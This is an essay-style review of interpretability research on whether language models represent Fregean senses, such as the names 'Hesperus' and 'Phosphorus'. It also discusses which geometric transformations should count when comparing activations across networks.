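"Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, even though Superman is Clark Kent. Philosophers call a context *referentially opaque* if replacing an expression with another for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether two early language models, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, represent opacity.

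The study paired names with descriptions, such as "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space", and kept only the pairs that the model could match. Replacing a name with its description can change whether a sentence is true, since a woman may want to meet Gagarin, her neighbour, without wanting to meet the first person in space. In other sentences the replacement makes no difference. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are true in the same circumstances. A probe received the activations for both sentences in a pair and had to classify them as equivalent or not.

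The probe classified every simple pair correctly, but it could do this by detecting verbs such as "wants". Wu and colleagues therefore put an opaque clause and a transparent clause in every sentence, so that the answer depended on which clause contained the exchanged expression. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, close to chance. They also compared the cosine similarity of activations for equivalent and non-equivalent sentence pairs, and found no significant difference in either model (p = 0.64 and 0.45).

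These results don't show that the models gave "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" the same sense. The two expressions present Gagarin differently in both transparent and opaque contexts, but the difference affects whether the sentence is true only in opaque ones. A model could represent the two modes of presentation quite differently and still not distinguish the verbs that create opaque contexts from those that don't.

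Wu and colleagues also trained small models on equations between logical formulas. A probe could recognise equivalent formulas only if the training data included trivial equations of the form a = a. The probe's accuracy was 50.5% without them and 92.7% with them. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is uninformative to someone who understands "is", but a learner may need sentences like it to work out what "is" means.

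### Do mentions of one thing form a cluster?

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, examined how five models represent mentions of people, places and organisations. They gave each model a sentence twice, so that the whole sentence was already in context when the name appeared again, and recorded the activation at the end of the name's second occurrence. They tested how well a cluster around each entity's average activation included mentions of that entity and excluded mentions of others. A score of 1 means perfect separation.

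The models' overall scores were between about 0.8 and 0.9 for ambiguous names, such as "Georgia", which names both a country and an American state, and between 0.66 and 0.8 for entities with several names. Scores dropped noticeably when the names were spelled very differently, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés". Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 in such cases.

Before measuring distances, Sakata and colleagues reduced the activations to 20 dimensions by linear discriminant analysis. This method uses the entity labels to find directions in which mentions of different entities vary a lot compared with mentions of the same entity. Reducing the dimensions was reasonable, because even random points scored almost perfectly in a high-dimensional space. But the result shows only that a suitable linear map brings mentions of one entity together, not that they lie close together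 in the original activations.

This makes the evidence unusually robust to stretching the original space. The analysis would normally find the corresponding directions and give the same clusters, even if the stretch changed every nearest neighbour. But the clusters are evidence about reference. If "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" had different senses, the difference would lie within the cluster for Venus, where the analysis is designed to suppress variation.

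The clusters were also clearest about a fifth of the way through the models, where a difference in activations may have little effect on the output. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swapped activations between uses of the same word in two unrelated senses. In Llama-3.2-3B, the resulting predictions overlapped with those for the other use by about 0.3 when the swap was made in early layers and 0.95 when it was made in late ones.

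### Answers that depend on the name

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase or translate questions and then compared its answers to the two versions. The model was often inconsistent, even about simple facts. Its answers could also be consistent but wrong, as when the model gives Morocco's capital as "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German.

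Ohmer and colleagues call the different versions "senses", but acknowledge that this is a loose use of Frege's term, because two expressions can share a sense. They attribute the inconsistencies to differences in how the model understands the task from version to version. Like a poor command of German, this isn't a difference in how the model represents Morocco. The experiment also didn't measure activations.

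Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They used Wikipedia's redirects to collect 15,888 pairs of questions that differ only in the name used for the subject. One of the 13 models they tested, Pythia-12B, answered that David Guetta is a DJ but that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, is an actor. It also correctly named the sport "Pepillo II" played but got it wrong when the question used his full name, José García Castro. Spelling variants changed the models' answers least, while aliases and abbreviations changed them much more.

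Some of this comes from frequency. Nishida and colleagues counted how often the training text mentioned each entity and how often it used each name. For Pythia-12B, accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.142 with the entity's frequency, controlling for the name's, and 0.074 with the name's frequency, controlling for the entity's. Both correlations are weak, but the first suggests that learning about something under one name helps a model answer questions about it under another.

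Showing that two names form a Frege pair requires evidence that the model has information about the person under each name. The model can answer questions about Guetta under that name but not under his alias, Jack Back. This difference doesn't establish a Frege pair, because the model may be unable to connect "Jack Back" to anyone, in which case it has no second way of representing Guetta.

### When the model denies an identity

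*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether two names belong to the same person. It used 601 pairs, each containing a person's usual name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. Both names appeared in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It rejected more than 98% of the false pairs in both scripts.

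A probe trained only on activations for the Latin names did much better on the Devanagari names, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false pairs) of 0.925. Spelling could have explained this, because a classifier that used five simple measures of how similar the names looked scored 0.933. When Gopal and colleagues chose false pairs with more similar spellings, the spelling classifier fell to 0.796, while the probe still scored 0.908. So the activations contained information that those five measures missed, though that information could be about familiarity or subtler features of spelling.

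Whether Qwen denied that two names belong to one person depended largely on its threshold for answering "yes". Adding one constant to the difference between its "yes" and "no" scores raised balanced accuracy from 0.525 to 0.879. This makes Frege's constraint harder to apply. The constant is added at the very end, so it removes many denials without changing any activation, and a denial may not mean that Qwen doubts the identity. A test for Frege pairs should therefore compare their scores with those of control pairs, not just count answers.

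Gopal and colleagues also replaced activations for the Devanagari names with ones from runs that used Latin names. In the middle layers, replacing them at the second name greatly raised the score for "yes", but replacing them at the first had little effect. Differences at the second name therefore affected the judgment, which a probe alone can't establish.

### Four sentences about a bank

Iman Poernomo's *A Type Theory of Sense* sets out explicit rules for when separation in a space counts as a difference in sense. In its main example, a version of GPT-3.5 continues the sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset." Poernomo picks out four of the continuations:

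- A: Someone keeps watch outside while the narrator enters the small bank.
- B: The bank is closed and its grounds are deserted.
- C: The people are standing on the opposite riverbank.
- D: The narrator's group paddles up to the bank in kayaks.

A separate model converted each continuation into an embedding. Poernomo then measured the cosine distance between them, which is 1 minus the cosine.

| | B | C | D |
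|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.585 | 0.691 | 0.698 |
| B | | 0.720 | 0.652 |
| C | | | 0.455 |

Two sentences are linked if the distance between them is at most a chosen threshold, and they belong to the same group if a chain of links connects them. At a threshold of 0.40 there are no links, so each of the four sentences is its own group. At 0.60, A links to B and C links to D, which gives one group about a building and one about a river. At 0.70, all four sentences form one group.

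Poernomo uses "instrument" to mean a distance measure together with a threshold, and holds that two senses differ only relative to an instrument. Lowering the threshold can split groups of states but never join them. Raising it or changing the distance measure might put two previously separated states in the same group.

Poernomo applies this to Venus. One instrument separates the states for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" by how they present the planet, and another, which uses astronomical calculation, joins them. The discovery that Hesperus is Phosphorus comes from the second instrument and doesn't cancel the first instrument's result. This explains how people who know about the identity can still think of Venus in two ways. It also explains why the discovery is informative, since "Hesperus is Phosphorus", unlike "Hesperus is Hesperus", doesn't hold on every instrument without measurement.

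However, any two states at different points separate if the threshold is low enough, so a difference on some instrument can't be sufficient for a difference in sense. The distances in the table give two groups only for thresholds from 0.585 up to 0.652. Just below that range, A and B separate while C and D stay together, which gives three groups. We can tell that two is right because we already know that "bank" has two meanings. For two names of Venus, we would have to know whether they differ in sense before we could choose the threshold. For larger samples, Poernomo counts only groups that are big enough and persist over a range of thresholds, but acknowledges that this requirement is statistical and doesn't follow from the theory.

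Whether two names form a Frege pair doesn't depend on which embedding model a researcher uses. This objection wouldn't apply to an instrument that was part of the thinker, such as a later layer that responds differently to the two states. In the bank example, GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences and the distances came from another model, so they are evidence about how the texts differ, and only indirectly about how GPT-3.5 represented the bank.

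### Thresholds and chains

The same four sentences show why a threshold needs chains. B and C are each within 0.70 of A, but they are 0.720 apart. Being within 0.70 is therefore not transitive, although sameness of sense must be. Being connected by a chain is transitive, because a chain from B to A and one from A to C form a chain from B to C.

But the result now depends on which other sentences are in the sample. If we had sampled only B and C, they would form two groups at 0.70. Adding A puts them in one group without changing either's activation. A researcher could likewise merge the modes of presentation of "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" by recording a few more sentences whose activations lie between them. Including every activation the network could produce would remove the dependence on sampling, but it might put nearly all of them in one group.

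This happened in one of Poernomo's experiments, in which GPT-3.5 wrote 200 passages to fit between the bank sentence and a neutral ending. Each passage got a score for whether it was nearer to the financial or the river meaning. The scores had two peaks, but the grouping method didn't find two persistent groups, because the passages' shared storytelling style linked them. Poernomo treats the groups as facts about a sample. This is reasonable for a measurement, but it seriously limits a theory of what a thinker has in mind.

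Grouping by chains also depends on the coordinates. In the H, P, M example, a threshold of 2.5 groups "Hesperus" only with "Mars" before the function-preserving stretch and only with "Phosphorus" after it.

### Teaching a fact under one name

Research on knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model, already includes part of a better test. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes changing a model's answer about who the singer Prince's sibling is, then asking the same question using his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. *UniEdit* (2025) includes similar questions, and others about whether two descriptions refer to the same entity.

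*SUIT* (2025) compared three editing methods on 100 edits. With two of them, the changed fact always carried over to the subject's alias, but the third, MEMIT, scored only 0.131. MEMIT also scored 0.074 at preserving facts that should have stayed the same, against 1.000 for the others, so it may have damaged the model. All three methods scored zero when the question described the subject instead of naming it, as in "the founder of Paisley Park Records", though these questions need an extra step of recall. Success with aliases is weak evidence that the names share a sense, because an alias like "Prince Roger Nelson" contains the original name and the model has probably read that both belong to the same person.

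In a small experiment by Poernomo, GPT-3.5 always gave Venus's distance correctly as 108 million km and affirmed the identity of the classical names about 90% of the time. Yet it made up facts about "Phosphorus" instead of applying the facts it had about Venus. It may have interpreted "Phosphorus" as the chemical element, or it may have agreed too readily that the names were identical in reference. If it did accept the identity, it failed to draw a very simple inference from it.

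Invented names would avoid many of these problems. Suppose we train a model on texts about an invented planet, called "Velmar" when it appears in the evening and "Toskin" when it appears at dawn. A third name, "Rundel", belongs to another planet with an equally similar description. We match the names for length, frequency and topic, and exchange them between training runs so that spelling can't explain the result. We also include "Vel-mar", a spelling variant that should share Velmar's sense. The test then has four steps:

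1. Check that the model can answer questions about each planet and doesn't already accept that Velmar is Toskin. Measure the distances between the names' activations.
2. Train the model on a new fact under one name, such as "Velmar has eleven moons". Ask how many moons Toskin and Rundel have, and measure again.
3. Tell the model that Velmar is Toskin, without repeating the fact. Ask and measure again.
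4. For each stage, make function-preserving changes to a copy of the model and repeat the measurements.

Researchers could state the identity in the prompt or train the model further on it, and it would be best to try both on separate copies. Stating it in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so a new answer about Toskin would have to come from combining the identity with what the model already knew. But any added text changes the activations, so the comparison needs a similar prompt that identifies two unrelated names as a control.

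The order of the names may also matter. A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't name Mary Stone's husband. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that this happens because the model represents a person differently as the subject of a sentence and as the answer it has to predict. Similar networks could learn to reverse facts when each entity had its own input vector instead of a name. The test should therefore state the identity in both orders, and the model should have practice with other identities.

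A gradient step for one input also affects others with overlapping activations, and Wang and Sun argue that this can mix up what a model learns about people with similar names. The model could therefore come to attribute eleven moons to Toskin just because Toskin's activations overlap with Velmar's. Rundel serves as a control, since its activations should overlap with Velmar's about as much as Toskin's do.

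| Does the model apply the new fact? | What it would show |
|---|---|
| To Toskin and Rundel equally, before it learns the identity | The fact leaked between similar names, so the test says nothing about sense |
| To Toskin but not Rundel, before it learns the identity | The model already connects the two names, with either one sense or two that it takes to present one planet |
| To neither, before or after it learns the identity | The model can't use the identity, which is a failure of inference and no evidence of two senses |
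| To Toskin only after it learns the identity, and never to Rundel | Velmar and Toskin behave like a Frege pair |

Only the last outcome lets us ask whether the geometry encodes the difference in sense. With many such pairs, we could check whether distance predicts which ones need an identity statement before the model transfers a fact from one name to the other. If "Vel-mar" is as far from Velmar as Toskin is, but the model transfers the fact to "Vel-mar" without an identity statement, distance alone is a poor predictor. We could also replace Toskin's activation with Velmar's before the model learns the identity. If the model then answered that Toskin has eleven moons, the difference between those activations would affect what it infers.

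The function-preserving changes test the measurement. If rescaling hidden units changes which names are close together but leaves the answers the same, closeness at that reading point can't explain the answers. The changes have to come after the training for that stage, because rescaling also affects learning. Making them before step 2 would be a separate experiment on whether distances affect how far a new fact spreads.

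We can also measure the distance between the activations for Velmar and Toskin after the model learns that they are the same planet. If modes of presentation survive that discovery, the names should remain distinguishable even though the model now applies facts learned under one name to the other. If the activations merge, the earlier distance may have reflected the model's belief that there were two planets, not a difference between two ways of thinking about one planet.

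## Which transformations should a geometric account of sense allow?

Suppose someone claims that a model presents Venus in two ways because its activations for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have different nearest neighbours. Yao and colleagues hold that a claim like this is incomplete until it specifies four things:

- the group G of transformations that count as mere changes of description
- the kind of object the claim is about, such as an arrow, a subspace or a ranking of distances, and how G changes it
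- the procedure F that computes this object from the activations
- the predicate P, the property that the claim attributes to the object

If φ stands for the activations, m for an object and g for any member of G, the procedure and the predicate must satisfy

$$F(g\cdot\varphi)=g\cdot F(\varphi),\qquad P(g\cdot m)=P(m)$$

So transforming the activations and then computing the object must give the same result as computing the object and then transforming it, and the predicate must be invariant. In the claim about Venus, the object is a pair of rankings of other names by distance, the procedure measures and sorts the distances, and the predicate compares the names at the top. Similarity transformations leave the rankings unchanged, so the claim meets both requirements if G is the similarity group, but not if G also contains uneven stretches.

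A claim can be wrong about its object or its procedure as well as its group of transformations. Yao and colleagues give an example of the first from research on why models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues used one list of numbers in two ways. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and removed everything along its direction, where its length doesn't matter. Both interventions worked, but they involve different objects, so they aren't evidence for a single one. Parallel analysis, whose count of directions changed when Karasan rotated a language model, fails because of its procedure. Shuffling the activations differently wouldn't fix this, because, as Karasan proves, no random baseline built only from the activations can keep each unit's own values, transform correctly under rotations and remove the correlations between units all at once.

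### The smallest and the largest group

Every claim satisfies the two equations if G contains only the identity transformation. Yao and colleagues rule this out by requiring G to contain every function-preserving change that the architecture allows at the reading point. If a claim is true of one version of a network but false of another that computes the same function, it is about a particular set of weights rather than the model.

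Above this minimum, they prefer the largest group of transformations under which a claim remains true, because a larger group makes the claim stronger. "Mars lies halfway between Hesperus and Jupiter" remains true under every affine map. Someone who reports it only as a fact about distances is correct but claims less than the evidence supports.

*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) gives an example of this kind of check. It follows a small network's activations through training and divides the length of their path by the direct distance from start to finish. Renumbering or rotating the units leaves this ratio at 2.708. Rescaling each unit by a factor between 0.5 and 2, with compensating readout weights, changes the ratio by only 2.4% on average, but it shortens the path itself by about 5%, and more extreme factors could presumably have larger effects. By the standard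 of Yao and colleagues, the ratio supports claims up to rotation but not up to rescaling.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises two objections to a related proposal by Barbiero and colleagues, which defines interpretability through symmetries. The first is that the proposal doesn't explain how violating a symmetry leads to failures in practice. The second is that researchers may favour the symmetries that people find easy to interpret. Karasan's experiment partly answers the first objection, since rotating a model changed a working system's decision for about a quarter of texts. The second objection applies to any choice of a group larger than the architectural minimum, but not to the minimum itself, which depends only on the network.

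### Steering vectors and probes

A steering vector v is an arrow that researchers add to an activation. A linear probe is a list of weights w that turns an activation h into a number, w·h, so it transforms as a readout does. If every activation changes from h to Ah, the two change differently:

$$v\mapsto Av,\qquad w\mapsto (A^{-1})^\top w$$

Suppose the steering vector and the probe are both (1, 1). The stretch in the H, P, M example turns the steering vector into (2, ½) and the probe into (½, 2). Adding the steering vector still raises the probe's reading by 2, but the cosine between the two vectors falls from 1 to 0.47.

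Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts probes into steering vectors consistently under all invertible linear maps is the one that always returns zero. Two maps are enough to show this for the probe (1, 0), which reads only the first unit. Doubling the second unit doesn't change this probe, and neither does adding the first unit's value to the second. A consistent rule must therefore return a vector (a, b) that neither map changes. Doubling the second unit turns it into (a, 2b), so b must be 0. Adding the first unit to the second turns (a, 0) into (a, a), so a must be 0 too.

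An inner product lets us convert a probe's weights into a direction, but only isometries preserve this conversion, or similarities if we ignore length. So a researcher assumes an inner product if they train a probe to separate "Hesperus" from "Phosphorus" and then call its weights the direction in which the two senses differ. The probe is evidence that some difference exists, but the vector from one activation to the other is a different object from the weights and may point in a very different direction.

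### Conditions on the group

These requirements apply to any claim about a representation. The architectural minimum is demanding for a claim about sense, because function-preserving changes at hidden units go beyond renumbering and rescaling. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of these changes affects activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units.

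Suppose we copy the first unit of the H, P, M network, double the copy's incoming weights and give it a readout weight of zero. The outputs are still 0, 3 and 2. But the activation for "Mars" is now (2, 0, 4), so its distance from "Hesperus" grows from 2 to about 4.47. "Phosphorus" therefore replaces "Mars" as the nearest neighbour of "Hesperus".

Theiss and colleagues prove that adding units to a ReLU network can change its geometry almost arbitrarily without changing its function. If n inputs are in general position, the added units can make the table of inner products between their activations correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any other table. This takes at most n(n − 1)/2 − 1 more units than the smallest equivalent network has, or 4,949 for 100 inputs.

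Some features survive all these changes. Two ReLU units are similar if they switch on or off at the same boundary in the input space. If a set of similar units has a net nonlinear effect on the output, every equivalent network must contain at least one unit with that boundary. This supports a theory on which sense depends on which features are active, and counts against one on which sense depends on how far apart the activations are.

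The group also has to leave invariants that separate Frege pairs but not mere spelling variants, such as "Velmar" and "Vel-mar".

These invariants should also concern relations that the network uses. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory agrees with Shea that a relation between internal states has content only if some operation exploits it. An attention head compares embeddings by multiplying queries by keys, whereas a recurrent network, which compresses its past input into one list of numbers, has no operation for comparing them. Mallory describes attention as encoding distances between activations, which is too strong because the query-key products don't determine the distance between two keys. Williams, drawing on the literature on structural representation, adds that exploiting the relation should explain why the system succeeds at some task.

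Finally, comparing states in different places requires an explicit map between them. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers often take a direction from one layer and use it in another simply because both layers have d units. Copying a direction between a residual stream and a set of keys makes no sense without a map, but copying within one residual stream is more defensible than they suggest. Each layer adds its result to the stream, so any rotation that the weights absorb must be the same at every layer. Copying a direction from one layer to another therefore gives the same result whether it is done before or after the rotation. This makes the copy well defined, but the direction could still play a different role in the later layer.

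### Telling senses apart and matching them

A theory of sense must let us determine whether two states in one network present Venus in the same way. If senses are public, it must also let us identify the state in another network that matches "Hesperus". The second task requires much more, and a debate in philosophy helps explain why.

Gray, in *Indistinguishable Senses*, calls two representations *coordinated* when a thinker takes them to be of the same thing without needing a further belief that they are. Two thoughts about Hesperus are coordinated, so the thinker can combine them directly. Traditional Fregeans explain coordination by sameness of sense. *Relationists*, such as Kit Fine, treat it as a basic relation that could hold or fail to hold between representations that are otherwise exactly alike. In Fine's example, a woman in a symmetrical universe sees one man, Bruce, twice and takes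 him to be two people. She has two matching sets of thoughts about him, which are coordinated within each set but not across the two.

A network can have the same structure. Suppose an attention head's query and key for "Hesperus" are both (0, 1), and those for "Phosphorus" are both (0, −1). The product of query and key is 1 when the names match and −1 when they don't. The head could therefore combine two premises that use "Hesperus" without combining a premise that uses "Hesperus" with one that uses "Phosphorus". But reflecting the plane across its horizontal axis swaps the vectors for the two names and preserves every product. So the products alone are enough to distinguish the two senses, but not to determine which of two mirror-image states in another network matches "Hesperus".

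Gray doubts that perfect mirror cases are possible for thinkers. In a version by the philosopher James Pryor, an alien with eyes on long stalks sees one sphere through two eyes and takes it to be two spheres. Gray asks where new information from each eye goes, and which movements each set of thoughts guides. If the answers differ, a Fregean can count this as a difference in sense, but if they are the same, it is no longer clear that the case is possible. For a network, the equivalent question is whether any other input or readout distinguishes the two states, as the readout (0, 1) would.

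Sense also seems to require more than coordination. In *Minimal Fregeanism*, Gray describes a bear attacking Smith while Jones watches. The two have the same beliefs and desires about Smith, coordinated in the same way, but Smith has reason to curl up and Jones has reason to shout. Gray concludes that sense and coordination contribute separately to explaining what people do. If so, a geometry that keeps only the pattern of which states are the same or different leaves out part of what sense has to explain.

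For two thinkers, shared words may provide the match. Prosser (2019), in *Shared Modes of Presentation*, argues that sharing a mode of presentation requires a kind of transparency between the two people's thoughts, and that shared words help to bring it about. Two language models trained on English share words, so a researcher can pair their states for "Hesperus" without using the geometry. But a shared word doesn't guarantee a shared sense, since Peter's two uses of "Paderewski" have different senses.

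### Testing each group

| Group | What survives | Does a Frege pair stay distinct? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations of units | each unit's values, and all distances | yes, by distance or by which units are active | too small for ReLU units, keys and the residual stream |
| Rotations | distances and angles | yes, by distance | too small for ReLU units and keys; no evidence that networks use distances between separate states |
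| Similarities | ratios and order of distances | yes, by relative distance | the same as for rotations |
| Affine maps | lines, midpoints, subspaces | yes, if the difference lies in a subspace that spelling doesn't affect | small sets of states can't be matched across networks |
| Smooth reparameterizations | which states coincide, and the connectedness and dimension of whole surfaces | only as two different points, unless they lie on separate surfaces | no matching across networks, and no way to preserve addition |
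| Continuous deformations | the same, except smoothness | the same | the same, and sharp folds become harmless too |

For a plain layer of GELU units, the account needs to allow only permutations, since the weights generally can't compensate for any other transformation. For a residual stream with RMSNorm, it needs to allow only rotations. *Generalized Reduction to the Isotropy for Flexible Equivariant Neural Fields* (2026) restates a classical theorem that the distances of points from the origin and from one another determine their arrangement up to rotations and reflections. Any other rotation-invariant fact about the activations therefore follows from those distances.

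Affine maps include all the linear changes that the weights can absorb at the reading points discussed so far. But they preserve no structure to compare across networks unless the comparison includes more than d + 1 states. Within one network, they preserve more. For example, suppose spelling affects activations only along certain directions. Every affine map preserves whether the arrow from "Hesperus" to "Phosphorus" lies entirely in the subspace those directions span.

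Smooth reparameterizations are guaranteed to preserve only which states in a finite set are the same and which are different. *n-transitivity of certain diffeomorphism groups* proves this for any connected space of two or more dimensions. Gray's bear example suggests that preserving this pattern is not enough to preserve sense.

Another reason to exclude these maps doesn't depend on intuitions about bears. Transformers constantly add vectors, and linear maps preserve sums, but bending the plane by moving (x, y) to (x, y + x²) does not. The bend sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), so bending two copies of (1, 0) and then adding them gives (2, 2). Adding them first gives (2, 0), which the bend sends to (2, 4). If a theory of sense should respect the operations that the network performs, this is a reason to allow only linear maps.

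Continuous deformations may seem like the right group if neighbourhoods matter and exact distances don't. In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023) argue that the exact size of a large distance often matters little, because moving two stimuli farther apart doesn't help once a system can distinguish them perfectly. They therefore set distances below a lower limit to 0 and distances above an upper limit to 1, and rescale those in between. In simulations and brain scans, the resulting distance tables were robust to noise and individual variation but could still be used to distinguish network layers and brain regions.

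This is a sensible way to compare noisy measurements, but the tables aren't invariant under continuous deformations, despite the word "topology". With l = 2 and u = 3 in the H, P, M example, "Hesperus" is at distance 0 from "Mars" and 1 from "Phosphorus" before the stretch, and the reverse after it. Isometries preserve neighbourhoods that depend on a distance threshold, and similarities do too if the threshold scales with the data.

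### Transforming the activation and the readout together

None of the groups in the table meets every condition, because each applies only to activations, and networks with the same activations can compute different functions. If the H, P, M network had the readout (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), it would give 0 for both "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", although their activations would still be 3 apart. Braun and colleagues found that, in general, two-layer linear networks can share a geometry while computing different functions, and can compute the same function with different geometries. Theiss and colleagues found small ReLU networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated geometries.

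We could therefore assign a mode of presentation to an activation and its readouts together, and let the group act on both:

$$(h,\,W)\mapsto(Dh,\;WD^{-1})$$

Here W contains the weights of everything that reads the activation at that point. The architectural minimum is then easy to meet for linear changes, because D can be any invertible matrix. The products Wh, which the network certainly uses, stay the same. In the original network, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" give 0 and 3 both before and after the stretch. In a network with the readout (1, 0), both names give 0, and no change of coordinates can create a difference that this network would use.

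Normalisation complicates this slightly, because RMSNorm is not linear. We can treat it as part of the readout and transform it too, replacing the length it computes with the matching length in the new coordinates. An activation's length then counts as something the network uses. Some angles count too, because the length of a sum depends on the angles between the vectors that different layers have added to the residual stream. The network still doesn't use the angle between the summed activations for two names in this way.

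What else survives? *Tensor fundamental theorems of invariant theory* (2020) states the classical answer. Take any set of vectors v and linear readouts φ. Every polynomial in their coordinates that is invariant under all invertible linear maps is built from the products

$$\langle\varphi_i\mid v_j\rangle$$

of a readout with a vector. With three activations and one readout, there are just three such products, which here are 0, 3 and 2. *Weyl's Polarization in Classical Invariant Theory* (2026) gives the contrasting result for rotations, where inner products between two vectors, or between two readouts, survive as well. Moving from rotations to all invertible linear maps therefore means giving up the comparisons of one activation with another and keeping the comparisons of activations with readouts.

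### Is this just functional role?

The theorem gives critics a good argument that distances and angles, which made the proposal geometric, play no part in determining sense. The next step of the network receives the products. If only these are preserved, two states have the same sense when the network goes on to treat them in the same way. The theory then becomes a *functional-role* theory, on which a state's content depends on what it does in the system.

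One reply is that the theorem covers only polynomials, while invertible linear maps also preserve subspaces, certain ratios and facts of *incidence*, such as whether a point lies on a line. In the H, P, M example, suppose "Jupiter" is at (4, 0.3). Since "Hesperus" is at the origin, we can write

$$\text{Jupiter}=2\times\text{Mars}+0.1\times\text{Phosphorus}$$

The coefficients 2 and 0.1 stay the same under any invertible linear map. They aren't polynomials in the coordinates, because computing them requires division. They also show that incidence can come in degrees, since a coefficient of 0.1 means "Jupiter" nearly lies on the line through "Hesperus" and "Mars". But such coefficients exist only when there are more states than dimensions they occupy.

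This reply doesn't make geometry independent of function, though, because the same relation holds among the outputs of every linear readout. The readout (1, 1) gives 4.3 for "Jupiter", which is 2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3. The outputs of two independent readouts determine both coefficients. If (1, 1) is the only readout, many pairs of coefficients would give 4.3, and the network can't use the difference between them. So an incidence fact either follows from what the readouts do or concerns something the network doesn't use.

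The subspace that has no effect on a readout is more informative. The arrow from "Hesperus" to "Phosphorus" is (0, 3), which changes the output of the readout (1, 1) but not that of (1, 0). Each attention head in a transformer likewise reads only part of the residual stream, and that part stays the same when we change coordinates inside the head. We could therefore describe the difference between two names by listing the heads that can respond to it. For "Velmar" and "Vel-mar", these might be heads that process spelling, while for "Velmar" and "Toskin" they might include heads that retrieve facts. Such a list describes functional role, but unlike a list of the model's answers, it also locates the difference in the network.

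In a trained network, a head rarely ignores any difference completely, so we also need a measure of how much it responds. Yao and colleagues construct one for keys. If Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q that actually occur, and v is the arrow from one key to another, the squared distance between the keys is

$$v^\top\Omega\,v$$

This is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. Suppose H, P and M are keys and the queries (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally common. Then Ω is the identity matrix, and "Hesperus" is a distance of 2 from "Mars" and 3 from "Phosphorus". Stretching the keys changes the queries to (½, 2) and (½, −2) and Ω to diag(¼, 4), so the distances are still 2 and 3.

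These distances do depend on the texts, however. If nine queries in ten are (1, 1), the distance between "Mars" and "Phosphorus" falls from 3.61 to 1.84, and "Mars" replaces "Hesperus" as the nearest neighbour of "Phosphorus". As with other output-based distances, the drawback is that someone has to choose the inputs.

Geometry and function may not be clear alternatives. Almudévar and Ortega define two representations as functionally similar for a task if they carry the same usable information about its answer. They treat representational similarity as the special case where the task is to reconstruct the input. The more detailed the task, the closer functional similarity comes to representational similarity. Their definitions concern information, not distances, but they suggest that a sufficiently detailed account of functional role could make most of the distinctions people wanted from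 geometry.

Functional role already has a place in Fregean thought. Gray describes a tradition, including Gareth Evans, that identifies senses with ways of gaining information from objects and acting on them. The critic is probably right that distance does not independently help determine sense here. The theory can no longer be expected to establish sameness of sense from the activations alone, but it can still use geometry to describe which differences between states affect which parts of the network.

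### The argument in steps

The steps marked "author's inference" go beyond the works named in this section.

1. If a property changes under a function-preserving change, it belongs to a set of weights and not to the model's function. (Yao and colleagues)
2. A mode of presentation explains what a thinker can believe, doubt, infer and do at a given time. (The usual role of sense)
3. Function-preserving changes affect none of these, so they should preserve modes of presentation. (Author's inference from 1 and 2)
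4. A relation between states contributes to sense only if later processing depends on it. (Shea and Mallory defend this for representation; extending it to sense is the author's inference)
5. Distances between activations change at ReLU units and keys. They stay the same in a residual stream with RMSNorm, but there is no good evidence that later processing depends on the distance between two separate states. (The algebra and the evidence so far)
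6. Plain distance is therefore a poor candidate for the carrier of sense at all three reading points. (Author's inference from 3, 4 and 5)
7. Products of activations with readouts survive every invertible linear change of both, and the network uses them. (The algebra of readouts)
8. A geometric account should therefore assign senses to activations together with their readouts, and allow any invertible linear change that transforms both. (Author's inference from 3, 4, 6 and 7, and from the fact that networks add vectors)

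Step 8 is a recommendation rather than a proof, because another account could also satisfy steps 3 and 4. It also has the same problem as the readouts. If W contains only the next layer's weights, two states can differ in ways that no later part of the network responds to, but if W represents all later computation, it is no longer linear and the theorem about products doesn't apply.

Step 3 is the easiest to resist, because someone might hold that a way of thinking about Venus also includes how the thinker would learn about it. Then only transformations that preserve the course of training would preserve the mode of presentation. Under ordinary gradient descent, rotations preserve the course of training and uneven stretches don't, so Euclidean distance would matter after all. But under Adam, even a rotation can change what the network learns next. Whether two networks share a mode of presentation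 could then depend on which optimiser someone plans to use.
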